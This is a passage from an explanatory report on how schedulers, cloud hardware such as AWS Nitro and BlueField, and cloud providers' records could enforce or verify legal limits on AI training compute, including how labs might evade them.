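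Device taints, another DRA feature, could help carry out an order to cut a lab's computing power during a run. When an administrator taints a device, the scheduler avoids it when placing new pods. Kubernetes can also evict pods already using the device, which changing a quota can't do. The feature exists mainly for maintenance and faulty hardware, and pods stay where they are if their claims tolerate the taint. Users write the claims, so an administrator enforcing a cut this way would also need an admission policy that rejects claims tolerating the taint.

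### When an admission check is unavailable

ResourceQuota is part of the API server. For a more complicated check, such as comparing a job with a running total of FLOP, a site would probably use an admission webhook, a separate program that the API server calls before storing a request. The webhook can look up information from outside the cluster.

If the webhook doesn't respond, the API server follows a setting called the failure policy. "Fail" rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it through without the check. Fail is the default, and the API server waits 10 seconds for a response unless the administrator sets a different timeout, from 1 to 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

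Fail is the obvious choice for a compute limit, because with Ignore anyone who can take the webhook offline can bypass the limit. But Fail can stop work across the cluster. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* retells an incident described by the company Jetstack, in which an automatic repair replaced the servers running a webhook. The webhook had a Fail policy and covered a broad range of requests, so while it was down the API server rejected them all, including those needed to restart the webhook's own pods. The cluster could not recover by itself.

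Some developers choose availability instead. The webhooks in KEDA, a tool that adjusts the number of running pods to demand, default to Ignore, according to *Admission Webhooks* in the version 2.13 documentation.

Administrators can also exempt some requests from a webhook. Exempting the namespace where the webhook runs would help prevent an outage like Jetstack's, but a user with access to that namespace could then start GPU pods there without the check. The documentation warns against selecting requests by their labels unless the check is meant to be optional, since users can set labels themselves. It also shows how to let chosen users bypass a webhook in an emergency. These features are sensible for a company protecting itself from mistakes, but a verifier of a legal limit would have to establish who could use each exemption.

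### Administrators and policies stored on disk

The built-in role "cluster-admin" permits every action on every object in the cluster, including raising or deleting a GPU quota. The Kubernetes documentation recommends restricting who can change quotas, for example with an admission policy, a rule that the API server evaluates itself. But these policies are normally objects in the cluster too, so a cluster administrator can delete the policy and then change the quota.

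Ordinary webhooks and policies cannot stop a cluster administrator from deleting them, because Kubernetes doesn't apply them to changes in admission settings. If it did, a faulty rule could block its own repair. Kubernetes 1.36 introduced a partial remedy, which reached beta in 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). Administrators can store policies as files on the API server's disk, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can change these policies through the API. They can forbid anyone, including a cluster administrator, from changing a GPU quota or deleting other policies.

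Anyone with write access to the API server's disk can still edit the file. The API server watches the directory and loads a valid new version without a restart, so that administrators can fix mistakes. When a lab rents a managed Kubernetes service, the provider may run the API server and give the lab only cluster-admin rights, in which case the lab can't remove the policy by itself. If the lab runs its own API servers, its staff also have access to the disk and can change the policy there.

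The feature does leave some evidence, because each API server publishes a hash, a short code computed from its policy files that changes if anyone edits them. A cluster may have several API servers, each loading its own copy of the files, so Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* recommends comparing hashes to find servers whose files differ. A verifier could compare the hashes with that of an approved policy, but would be relying on software under the lab's control to report them accurately.

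### GPU work that the API server never sees

The kubelet can start pods without a request to the API server. It watches a directory on its node and runs any pod described in a file there. These are called static pods, and many clusters use them to run the API server itself, which can't accept requests until it is running.

After starting a static pod, the kubelet creates a "mirror pod" in the API server so that administrators can see it. If the quota plugin or another admission plugin rejects the mirror pod, the static pod keeps running but does not appear in the API.

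Anyone with full control of a server can use its GPUs without static pods, by starting a container or an ordinary Linux program directly. On a busy cluster, the scheduler would assign the same GPUs to other pods, which could cause visible problems. Taking the server out of the cluster first is the simplest way to avoid this.

Users who don't control a server may still be able to get around a GPU quota by running a privileged container. Such a container has access to the server's devices, so it can reach GPUs that its pod never requested, and ResourceQuota has no GPU request to count. One of Kubernetes' own examples of a policy to store on disk rejects privileged containers outside the system's own namespace, and a site that relied on GPU quotas would want a similar rule.

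A Kubernetes flaw disclosed in June 2025 could let a compromised server create mirror pods with access to devices the server was not authorized to use. The flaw was in the NodeRestriction plugin, which is off by default and is meant to limit each kubelet to changes concerning its own server and the pods assigned to it. On clusters using DRA, the plugin checked a pod's resource claims when a kubelet updated the pod's status but not when it created a pod, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-4563* (2025).

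The flaw affected early releases of versions 1.32 and 1.33, and upgrading fixes it. The official record rates its severity as low, at 2.7 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-4563* gives the same rating and adds that the kubelet's own checks usually prevent such pods from running. The flaw barely weakens a compute limit, because an attacker must already control a server and can then use that server's GPUs directly. But it shows how hard it is to meet Anderson's condition that the check always runs, since the developers had written the right check but applied it in only one of the two places that needed it.

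### Quotas in Google's Borg and Meta's MAST

Google had already separated quotas from scheduling in Borg, the internal system that Kubernetes' designers drew on. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma et al., 2015) describes how Borg checks a team's quota when someone submits a job and immediately rejects the job if the quota is too small. The scheduler then decides when and where admitted jobs run.

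A Borg quota is an amount of each resource, such as processors and memory, at a given priority and for a set period, typically months. Teams buy quota from an internal budget, and higher priorities cost more. Google sells no more production quota than a cluster can supply, but it oversells lower priorities because teams tend to buy more than they use. At the lowest priority, every user has unlimited quota, so quota doesn't limit how much idle capacity a job can use, but the job may wait indefinitely or lose its machines to more important work.

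Borg exempts its lowest-priority work from quotas, which suits a company that wants to keep its machines busy and make sure that important services always have room. A legal limit on compute, however, has to apply even when half the data center is idle. Anyone who proposed using a company's internal quotas as a legal limit would therefore need to know whether they exempt any class of work.

Meta's MAST (2024) addresses another weakness, the boundary between clusters. Engineers used to choose a region for each training job, which left some regions overloaded while others had spare GPUs. With MAST, they submit jobs to one global scheduler, which places both the job and its data. Choudhury and colleagues report that MAST lowered the ratio of high-priority GPU demand to GPU supply in the most overloaded region from 2.63 to 0.98.

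A scheduler in this position could compare a team's total use across all regions with one quota, whereas a Kubernetes administrator has to divide the quota among clusters beforehand. The global check would cover only jobs submitted through MAST, so a regional cluster that also accepted work directly from engineers would need its own check.

### Slurm on top of Kubernetes

Some sites run both of the schedulers described so far. Slinky, an open-source project from SchedMD, connects them in two ways, and the site's choice determines which scheduler limits the researcher's jobs.

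The first tool, slurm-operator, runs a complete Slurm cluster inside Kubernetes. The Slurm controller, the accounting service and the agents on the compute servers all run in pods. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* reports that the company uses it to train large language models on clusters of more than 8,000 GPUs, and found no measurable loss of GPU communication speed. (The "operator" in the name is a Kubernetes term for a program that manages other software.)

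In this arrangement, each server runs one Slurm worker pod. The pod requests the server's GPUs from Kubernetes once and keeps them while many Slurm jobs start and finish inside it. Kubernetes therefore shows a thousand worker pods holding 8,000 GPUs, whether Slurm is running one large training job, hundreds of small ones or none. When the researcher submits a job, it goes to Slurm's controller and never passes through Kubernetes admission.

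A ResourceQuota on the namespace then limits the size of the Slurm cluster. If the quota is 4,096 GPUs and each worker pod takes a whole eight-GPU server, Kubernetes rejects the 513th pod, so Slurm has at most 512 machines to assign. Slurm controls which users get those machines and for how long, so a limit on one project or on total GPU-hours has to be set in Slurm.

Kubernetes administrators can still change that limit indirectly. Slurm's configuration is stored in Kubernetes objects, and when someone edits them, Kubernetes passes the new version to the Slurm controller without stopping the scheduler. The configuration includes the setting that determines whether Slurm enforces limits. A verifier would therefore have to know who can edit those objects, as well as who has administrator rights in Slurm.

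The second tool, slurm-bridge, makes Slurm the scheduler for ordinary Kubernetes pods. Users send their requests to the API server, so ResourceQuota counts the GPUs in each pod before Slurm decides where to run it. The Kubernetes quota therefore applies to the researcher's own pods, and both systems can refuse or delay them.

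## Control planes that run outside the host server, such as AWS Nitro

Anyone with full control of a server can bypass Slurm and Kubernetes, but the Nitro System from Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs AWS's controls on separate hardware inside the server that the customer cannot access. AWS can stop the server or disconnect it from the network even when the customer runs every program on the main processors.

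This makes Nitro a much stronger way to limit a tenant than a scheduler on the tenant's own machines. It does not limit AWS, which designs the hardware, signs the software that runs on it and issues the commands.

### Why AWS moved its software off the server

AWS rents out computing power through EC2 as "instances", which are either virtual machines or whole physical servers. In EC2's early years, AWS ran its own software on the same processors as its customers' virtual machines. This software included the Xen hypervisor, which divided up each server, and programs that managed networking, storage and monitoring. It used as much as 30 percent of an instance's resources, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System*.

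Xen also protected the server's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware. If AWS had given a customer the whole machine without a hypervisor, the customer could have altered the firmware.

AWS began designing a replacement in 2012. It moved networking to a separate card in 2013 and remote storage in 2014. By 2017 it had also moved the control plane software and the remaining I/O functions, and had replaced Xen with a much smaller hypervisor. Because the hypervisor no longer had to protect the hardware or connect it to the network, AWS could offer bare-metal instances, which run without the hypervisor.

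### The parts of a Nitro server

| Part | Location | Function | Used in bare-metal mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro Controller | Separate card | Receives commands from the EC2 control plane and manages the rest of the server | Yes |
| Networking and storage cards | Separate cards | Carry data between the server and the outside | Yes |
| Nitro Security Chip | Main board | Blocks unauthorized firmware changes and controls when the main processors may start | Yes |
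| Nitro Hypervisor | Main processors | Divides processors, memory and GPUs among virtual machines | No |

Each Nitro card is a small computer with its own processor and firmware, as AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains. The cards share a case and a power supply with the main board, but customers' programs run only on the main board. AWS also attaches a Nitro Controller to Apple's Mac Mini over Thunderbolt, so the design can work with a computer that AWS did not build.

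When a server powers up, the Controller starts first and checks its own software. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that records the software a machine loads and can withhold encryption keys if that software has changed. If the Controller fails this check, the server does not go into service. Otherwise, the Controller checks the main board's firmware and then tells the Security Chip to let the main processors start. The Security Chip controls the processors' reset pins, electrical contacts that can hold a processor inactive.

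On servers that need a hypervisor, the Controller supplies a fresh copy through a device that the main board treats as a read-only startup drive. The hypervisor has no networking code and no way for anyone to log in.

### Stopping an instance

Suppose the researcher's lab has rented 2,500 virtual machines with eight GPUs each, and AWS decides to stop one of them. The reason might be a request from the lab, an unpaid bill or a government order. The command goes through these steps:

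1. A component of the EC2 control plane contacts the server's Nitro Controller over a dedicated network. The Controller is the server's only connection to the control plane.
2. The Controller verifies cryptographically which component is calling.
3. It checks whether that component may stop instances. AWS gives each component permission only for the operations it needs, so one that only collects performance data should not have this right.
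4. The Controller checks that the command is valid and logs the call.
5. It passes the command to the hypervisor over a private channel, and the hypervisor stops the virtual machine.
6. The Controller returns the result to the control plane.

The Controller never initiates communication with the control plane, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. Even logs and performance data stay on the Controller until the control plane requests them. AWS treats any attempt by the Controller or the hypervisor to initiate a connection as a sign of a fault or a break-in.

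A server therefore presumably keeps running if it loses contact with the control plane. This suits a cloud business, because a fault in AWS's management systems should not interrupt its customers' work. But a compute limit enforced through the control plane works only if the connection is up when the limit is reached and someone sends the command.

On a bare-metal server, only the fifth step differs. There is no hypervisor to receive the command, so the Controller uses the Security Chip and a private connection to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that manages a server independently of its main processors. Neither depends on the tenant's operating system, so the tenant cannot block a stop command by changing the software it runs.

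AWS can also disconnect the server from the outside network, because all traffic to that network passes through the Nitro cards, with or without a hypervisor. If AWS blocked that traffic, the server's eight GPUs could still compute on their own, but the server could no longer exchange data with the other 2,499 machines and would drop out of the training run.

These controls are coarse on bare metal because they act on a whole server. If a regulator ordered AWS to halve the cluster, AWS could quickly stop 1,250 servers, but it could not choose which of the lab's jobs to end. A training job spread across all 2,500 servers would probably crash and lose the work done since its last checkpoint.

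AWS could enforce a cap on total use without seeing the tenant's jobs, by recording when each server starts and stops. The earlier budget of 7.0 × 10^7 GPU-hours equals about 8.8 × 10^6 server-hours, and AWS could stop all 2,500 servers once they had used it up.

AWS's service terms (2026) also allow it to terminate or replace EC2 resources because of failure, retirement or "other AWS requirements", and customers give up any right of physical access to the servers. Capacity Blocks, which are fixed-term reservations of machines for AI work, are a commercial example of a cap on simultaneous GPUs with an end date. In the last 30 minutes of a reservation, AWS may terminate the customer's instances without notice and prevent new ones from starting.

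The terms are less clear about a compute limit set by law. They let AWS act without notice on a government order, but that clause concerns illegal or otherwise prohibited content, not how much computing a customer uses. A government that wanted AWS to enforce a limit would do better to write that duty into law than to rely on this clause.

### AWS's promises about its staff

AWS says that no system or person, including its own employees, can log in to a Nitro server, read an instance's memory or access customer data in encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server have to use a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS makes the same claim about data that customers send to GPUs.

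The restriction makes subtle faults on production servers harder to investigate. Staff can't log in, so they sometimes have to work with the customer to reproduce a fault on special test hardware.

In 2023 AWS added the restriction to its service terms. In the new clause, AWS promises that staff have no technical means to read, copy or change customers' content on Nitro instances (AWS, 2023). It says the remaining commands let staff "operate the system without access to Your Content". AWS can still stop a customer's work under these terms.

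Through a product called Outposts, AWS installs Nitro-based equipment on customers' premises. Its 2026 service terms exclude Outposts from any commitment that depends on AWS controlling physical security, power or networking. Customers have to prevent tampering, and the equipment may contain tamper monitoring. The same problem would arise if a lab hosted another party's control hardware in its own data center, and the lab would have a stronger motive to tamper than an Outposts customer does.

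### NCC Group's review

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review seven security claims about its Nitro System. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *AWS Nitro System API e Rivendicazioni di Sicurezza*, concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all of them. Liguori lists the claims for AWS in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Four are that AWS staff have no access to servers or customer data. Two are that administrative commands always require authentication and authorization, and that AWS always logs them. The last is that servers run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install on them directly.

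NCC Group reviewed the administrative commands, how AWS develops them, and the roles of the staff who use them. Its consultants interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the chief engineer, and read internal design documents. They did no practical testing and did not examine the implementation in depth. Redford and Kuan state that they cannot confirm whether the system AWS built matches the design they reviewed.

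The review also excluded:

- a general assessment of the EC2 control plane
- the hypervisor and the software on the Nitro cards
- the cards themselves
- the physical environment and its security controls

The first exclusion matters most for compute limits because the control plane would have to keep the total, compare it with the limit and decide when to send a stop command. NCC Group reviewed how a server handles such a command but not the systems that would decide to send it. Wilson (2026) says in the conference slides *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the review affirmed all of Nitro's security claims. This fairly describes the review's conclusion, but that conclusion applies only to the design.

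According to the review, an employee needs a short-lived token to use an administrative command, and the token works only for particular resources. Quotas also limit how many resources the employee can affect in a given period, so a malicious employee should do no more damage than a small hardware failure.

The same quotas could delay an emergency shutdown. If AWS staff had to stop 2,500 servers by hand, one person might not have permission to stop them all quickly. AWS could presumably raise the quota or send the commands through its automated systems, but a regulator that depended on a fast shutdown would want AWS to rehearse it.

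### What the Isolation Engine proofs cover

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of Nitro. In June 2026 it released instances that run on its new Graviton5 processor and include a component called the Nitro Isolation Engine (InfoQ, 2026). *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the engine as a small program beneath the hypervisor that controls which parts of physical memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through the engine.

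AWS used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification in every possible case. Ordinary tests check only selected cases. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, names four properties that AWS has proved:

- Confidentiality and integrity: no unauthorized party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Functional correctness: each verified command to the engine has the effect that its specification describes.
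- Absence of runtime errors: the engine does not fail unexpectedly while running.
- Memory safety: the engine does not read or write memory outside the proper bounds.

The proof of confidentiality compares two states of a server that differ only in one virtual machine's private data. An observer outside that machine cannot tell by watching the system which state the server is in, except through information that the machine may release. For integrity, AWS proved that operations on one virtual machine do not change the private state of any other.

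The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when Mulligan announced them in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in a 2026 conference abstract. The proofs cover the main commands that create, run and remove virtual machines, but not yet the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs. They also assume that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler correctly translates the engine's source code into machine instructions.

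This is much less than AWS once claimed. All Things Distributed described formal verification as proving that the whole Nitro System "has no bugs". The more recent publications list what the proofs leave out. Saidi says AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs.

For a compute limit, the proofs make the last step of a stop command more reliable. Once a command to remove a virtual machine reaches the engine on a Graviton5 server, the engine should carry it out as specified. AWS also reports a proof that no message from the network can cause a memory error in the Nitro Controller code that reads commands.

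These proofs do not cover how many virtual machines AWS starts or how long they run. The Isolation Engine is also available only on Graviton5 instances, while NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers, like those in the researcher's example, use Intel processors. A bare-metal server has no Nitro Hypervisor, so the proofs about isolating the hypervisor's virtual machines do not apply to it.

### What a tenant can attest

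AWS customers can obtain evidence of which software their own instances have loaded. This evidence, called an attestation, is a statement signed by hardware.

NitroTPM provides the functions of a TPM to an EC2 instance. A customer can start the instance from an Attestable AMI, a software template designed for attestation, and then use NitroTPM to prove what the instance loaded. AWS says this proves to any party that only trusted software, drivers and startup processes are running. Wilson's timeline dates NitroTPM to 2022 and attestation of whole instances to 2025.

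Nitro Enclaves, which AWS introduced in 2020, protect a smaller part of a customer's work. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* describes an enclave as a separate virtual machine that uses processors and memory taken from the customer's existing one. An enclave has no permanent storage, and even the customer's own administrators can't log in to it. A customer can require an enclave to attest to the software it is running before giving it an encryption key or other sensitive data.

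A lab could run an approved program that counts training operations, then use attestation to show a verifier that a particular instance ran that program. The verifier would have to trust AWS, because AWS supplies the hardware and software that produce the attestation.

Attestation would still not show how many instances the lab rents in total. Suppose the lab rents 2,500 instances with the approved program and another 2,500 without it. The attestations from the first group would all be valid, but the verifier would learn nothing about the second. Only the EC2 control plane has a full list of the lab's instances, and NitroTPM and Enclaves do not attest the control plane.

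### Privacy claims and limits on AWS itself

A limit could also apply to AWS itself. If an international agreement capped Amazon's own AI training at 10^26 FLOP, Amazon could exceed the cap without breaking any of its promises about Nitro. No employee would have to read a customer's data, and the control plane could start the extra instances through authorized, logged commands.

The logs would be useful evidence if a verifier could trust them to be complete, but AWS keeps them. Redford and Kuan report that the log of administrative commands is part of a system that the Nitro development team created and manages. They also describe continuous monitoring for suspicious activity, which may catch a rogue employee but is unlikely to flag a training run that Amazon's management has approved.

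Nitro comes closer than Slurm or Kubernetes to Anderson's reference monitor when the limit applies to a tenant. Every command from the control plane has to pass through the Controller, the tenant can't alter the Controller, and AWS has kept the hypervisor small. When the limit applies to AWS itself, Nitro fails the requirement to be tamper-proof, because AWS writes and signs the software on the cards and can update it while customers' instances keep running. The safeguards that NCC Group reviewed prevent one employee from installing unauthorized code, but they don't prevent the company from approving a change.

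### NVIDIA BlueField and other off-host processors

AWS developed Nitro for its own cloud, but other providers can buy similar hardware from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's BlueField cards, which it calls data processing units (DPUs), combine a network connection with separate processors and memory. A provider can run its control software on the card and leave the server's main processors to the tenant. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores, up to 128 GB of memory, its own BMC and a separate network port for management.

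Servers in an AI cluster usually connect to two networks. The front-end network links them to users and applications, while the back-end network carries data between GPUs during training. Providers already use BlueField cards to control the front-end network. The back-end network uses other cards, called SuperNICs. Software on the server itself has traditionally configured these cards, and on a bare-metal server the tenant controls that software.

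For its Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, NVIDIA announced a design called ASTRA that gives the provider control of both networks. Each SuperNIC connects directly to the BlueField-4 card, which sets the SuperNIC's network rules. The tenant can send data through the SuperNIC but can't see or change its configuration.

A provider that controls the back-end network could cap the size of a training run without stopping any servers. GPUs in a large run have to exchange data constantly, so the provider could divide the cluster into groups that cannot communicate with each other. This would limit the number of GPUs per training run but not total computing, since the lab could still train a separate model in each group. In a cluster of NVL72 racks, the smallest group would probably be one rack of 72 GPUs, because NVLink also connects the GPUs within a rack directly.

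AWS describes Nitro hardware that can stop a server by holding its main processors in reset. NVIDIA's documents concentrate on networking, storage and security, and don't describe BlueField-4 as able to do this. A provider would normally switch off a bare-metal server through the server's own BMC.

Microsoft's Azure Boost and Google's Titanium also move networking and storage work from a server's main processors to separate hardware. This does not by itself mean that either company can stop a bare-metal server the way AWS can, so a rule that depended on this power would need to require it explicitly.

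BlueField can separate a provider from its tenant only if the provider keeps administrator control of the card. A cloud company that leases out servers can keep that control. If a lab buys the same servers for its own data center, it also gets the BlueField cards, and its staff can change the network rules on them.

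## What cloud providers can limit and record about their customers

A cloud provider that keeps administrator control of its hardware can refuse a customer more GPUs, cut the customer off and record every machine it leases out. These powers are most useful to a regulator when the provider and the customer are separate companies and the limit applies to the customer. The provider's records can often prove that a customer did not rent enough computing power to break a limit. They are weaker evidence of what the customer did with the machines, and they don't cover machines rented elsewhere.

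### Quotas, suspension and identity checks

Large cloud providers give every account a quota for GPU machines. AWS counts this quota in virtual processors and sets it separately for each account and region. A machine with eight H100s counts as 192 virtual processors, so the researcher's 2,500 machines would need a quota of 480,000. A new account starts far below this, so the customer has to ask for more, which gives the provider a chance to find out who the customer is and what the machines are for.

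A cloud provider's quota, like a Kubernetes quota, limits only the number of machines held at one time, and lowering it does not stop machines that are already running. A customer with two accounts has two quotas. To cap a whole company, the provider would have to know which accounts belong to it and add up their machines across regions.

Heim and colleagues rate suspending an account as highly feasible and already widely used. They also describe milder steps, such as stopping one job, reducing the number of machines the customer can use, or charging a fine. A provider could also refuse to begin a large lease until the customer proves it has notified the government of a planned training run.

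In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The Guardian had reported the previous month that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from mass surveillance. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the decision to employees on September 25 and said that the review Microsoft opened after the report had found evidence for parts of it.

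Smith said Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's data but had relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Ordinary records were therefore enough to justify a cut-off, but only after journalists had told Microsoft what to look for. The process took seven weeks. The Guardian later reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article.

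A provider also has to know who it is cutting off. Banks call this "know your customer", and many proposals for AI use the same name. Providers already collect customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses they log in from, but customers can falsify much of this. Heim and colleagues suggest stricter checks for the few customers who rent enough GPUs to train a leading model, modeled on those banks apply to high-risk clients. For example, a bank may commission a report on who ultimately owns a company. Without such a check, a suspended lab could return under the name of a new company.

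### Four roles and the data behind them

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers in AI regulation:

- **Securer:** the provider protects models and data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** it stores information about customers and their use of its machines.
- **Verifier:** it actively checks who its customers are and whether their work matches what they have declared.
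- **Enforcer:** it restricts or ends access when a customer breaks a rule.

The security role does not limit how much computing a customer uses. The other three roles (record keeping, verification and enforcement) build on each other, since a provider can't check a customer's declaration without records and shouldn't cut off a customer without checking. A record keeper can hold information until an authority with legal power asks for it, while a verifier has to look for violations. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as a separate duty, which the law could require for all large training runs or only for suspected violations.

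They also set out which data providers hold, based on interviews and published privacy policies:

| Data | Do providers collect it now? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name and payment card | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data, such as the type of machine and hours of use | Yes, to charge customers | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster data, such as power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
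| Node data from each server, such as GPU utilization and memory traffic | Some do | Partly, in the same way and at a similar cost |
| Workload data, such as code, training data and settings | No, and they generally can't inspect it | Depends on future tools for proving facts about it |

Billing data is hard to falsify because the provider counts the machines used and has a commercial reason to count them correctly. Workload data is the most informative, but customers pay to keep it secret. Heim and colleagues hope that hardware attestation will eventually let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing the rest.

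The scheme depends on the provider being willing to report its customer. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and each investor also supplies its partner with computing power. Heim and colleagues warn that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both companies profit from faster AI development. They recommend closer outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program, and suggest that governments might eventually license the providers themselves.

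### An upper bound from billing records

A provider can calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer did without knowing anything about the customer's jobs. It multiplies each GPU's peak rate by the time the customer held that GPU, then adds up the results. No single job on those GPUs can have used more than this total. Heim and colleagues call this kind of calculation compute accounting.

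Suppose a customer rents 2,048 H100s for 60 days, or about 2.9 million GPU-hours. At the peak FP8 rate, this gives:

2,048 GPUs × 5.18 × 10^6 seconds × 1,979 × 10^12 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider can now rule out a training run of 10^26 FLOP on these machines, even if the customer lied about what it did. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, it would also need measurements of the GPUs' utilization and the number format they used. If they ran in BF16 at 40 percent utilization, the total was 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

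Most customers rent so little compute that the provider can rule them out with the first calculation. It can then identify the few that remain early and reserve closer checks for them. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold.

The bound covers only what the customer rented from that provider. A lab could train a model for two months on one cloud, copy it to another and continue there. Each provider's bound would be correct, but neither would cover the whole run.

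### Telling training from other work

When a customer rents enough GPUs to exceed a threshold, billing records don't show whether it used them to train a model, answer users' questions or simulate the weather. Researchers call the task of distinguishing these uses workload classification. They train a program to do it from telemetry, the machines' readings of their power use, temperature and activity.

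Policy papers often quote an accuracy of 95 percent for workload classification, a figure that comes from MIT SuperCloud, a research cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran and labeled 3,430 jobs covering ten neural network designs, which they divided into 26 classes. Their best classifier was 93 percent accurate using one minute of readings from the middle of each job. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) exceeded 95 percent by summarizing the readings from the whole job.

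All the labeled jobs were AI training, so the classifiers learned to tell one neural network from another. Ansari cites the result as 95 percent accuracy in identifying AI training, but it does not measure how well the classifiers would separate training from other work.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU records. Weiss and colleagues split these records into a training set and a test set, and their paper describes no step to keep records from the same job together. If some jobs had records in both sets, the classifier was tested on records very similar to those it was trained on. Heim and colleagues add that the study used few hardware configurations, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer.

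In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether it is possible to tell that a GPU is training a model, which is the question that matters to a regulator. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, including training, inference (using a finished model) and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from NVIDIA's standard software, such as power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. None of these readings reveals the customer's code or data.

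Over five rounds, they then designed new ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them, which brought the total to 20 families of disguise. To simulate an unfamiliar disguise, they trained the classifier without one family and then tested it on that family.

| Test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| All runs together | 98.2% |
| Disguises the classifier had seen in training | 100% |
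| New disguises, designed without access to the classifier (average) | 95.2% |
| New disguises, designed with access to the previous classifier | 43–87% |
| New disguises spread over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |

The range of 43 to 87 percent applies only to an evader who has studied the previous version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier. The result is a reason to keep the classifier secret and update it often. It does not mean that ordinary disguises defeat it half the time.

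One reason to expect training to remain detectable is that it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same text. Training runs the text through the model once, as inference does, and then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first. A developer can spread the extra work over time but cannot train without it.

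The experiments were small, however, with at most eight GPUs running at once and about 117 GPU-hours in total. The researcher's 20,000-GPU job would use that much in 21 seconds. Detection was better on several GPUs than on one, partly because the GPUs in a training run exchange data in recognizable patterns. That is encouraging for large clusters, but nobody has yet shown that it holds on thousands of GPUs.

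False alarms could also be a problem. The classifier, which mainly classified 30-second stretches of readings, wrongly labeled other work as training in 3.06 percent of cases. If the same rate applied to every 30 seconds of an honest customer's inference, one GPU would set off about 88 false alarms a day. A provider would have to combine many results before acting. It could also require a higher score for an alarm, but would then miss more training.

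The provider also needs readings that the customer can't alter. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hypervisor, but a bare-metal tenant controls the operating system too. Even on many virtual machines, the driver that reads the GPU's counters runs inside the tenant's machine, so the provider would need another way to read them. If the limit applies to the operator itself, Rahman and Tajdari say the GPUs would need tamper-resistant hardware. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead proposes an outside power meter.

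### Compute structuring across accounts and providers

A threshold gives developers a reason to split a training run into parts that each stay below it. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid triggering a report. Developers might run the parts one after another or at the same time, using several accounts or providers. They might also disguise training as other work.

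Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for providers to catch this:

1. For each job, the provider calculates the total operations, the operations per second and the speed of the network between machines.
2. If any of these figures exceeds a set threshold, the provider marks the job as possible training. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job, so that the parts of a divided run still count.
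3. For each customer, the provider or a central body adds up the marked jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined total or rate is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The method depends on cooperation between providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host a leading training run, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They note that providers do such reporting only to a limited extent today. They also assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They count the method as a success if it forces the developer to take three years or more, because the leading models will be more advanced by then.

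They argue that, under these assumptions, the method catches every form of structuring they identified except one, which is described below. They did not test it on real or simulated jobs. They reason that a developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity but can't reduce the computing that the training needs, so a large job stays above the thresholds.

That argument works because the thresholds are broad. Suppose the rate threshold is set so that any customer below it would need at least three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, or the peak BF16 rate of 1,070 H100s. Any customer renting more than that would face inspection, including one that only runs a popular chatbot. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because few companies rent on this scale. An accurate classifier could reduce the number of inspections, but Rahman and Tajdari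 point out that the defense would then depend again on detecting disguised workloads.

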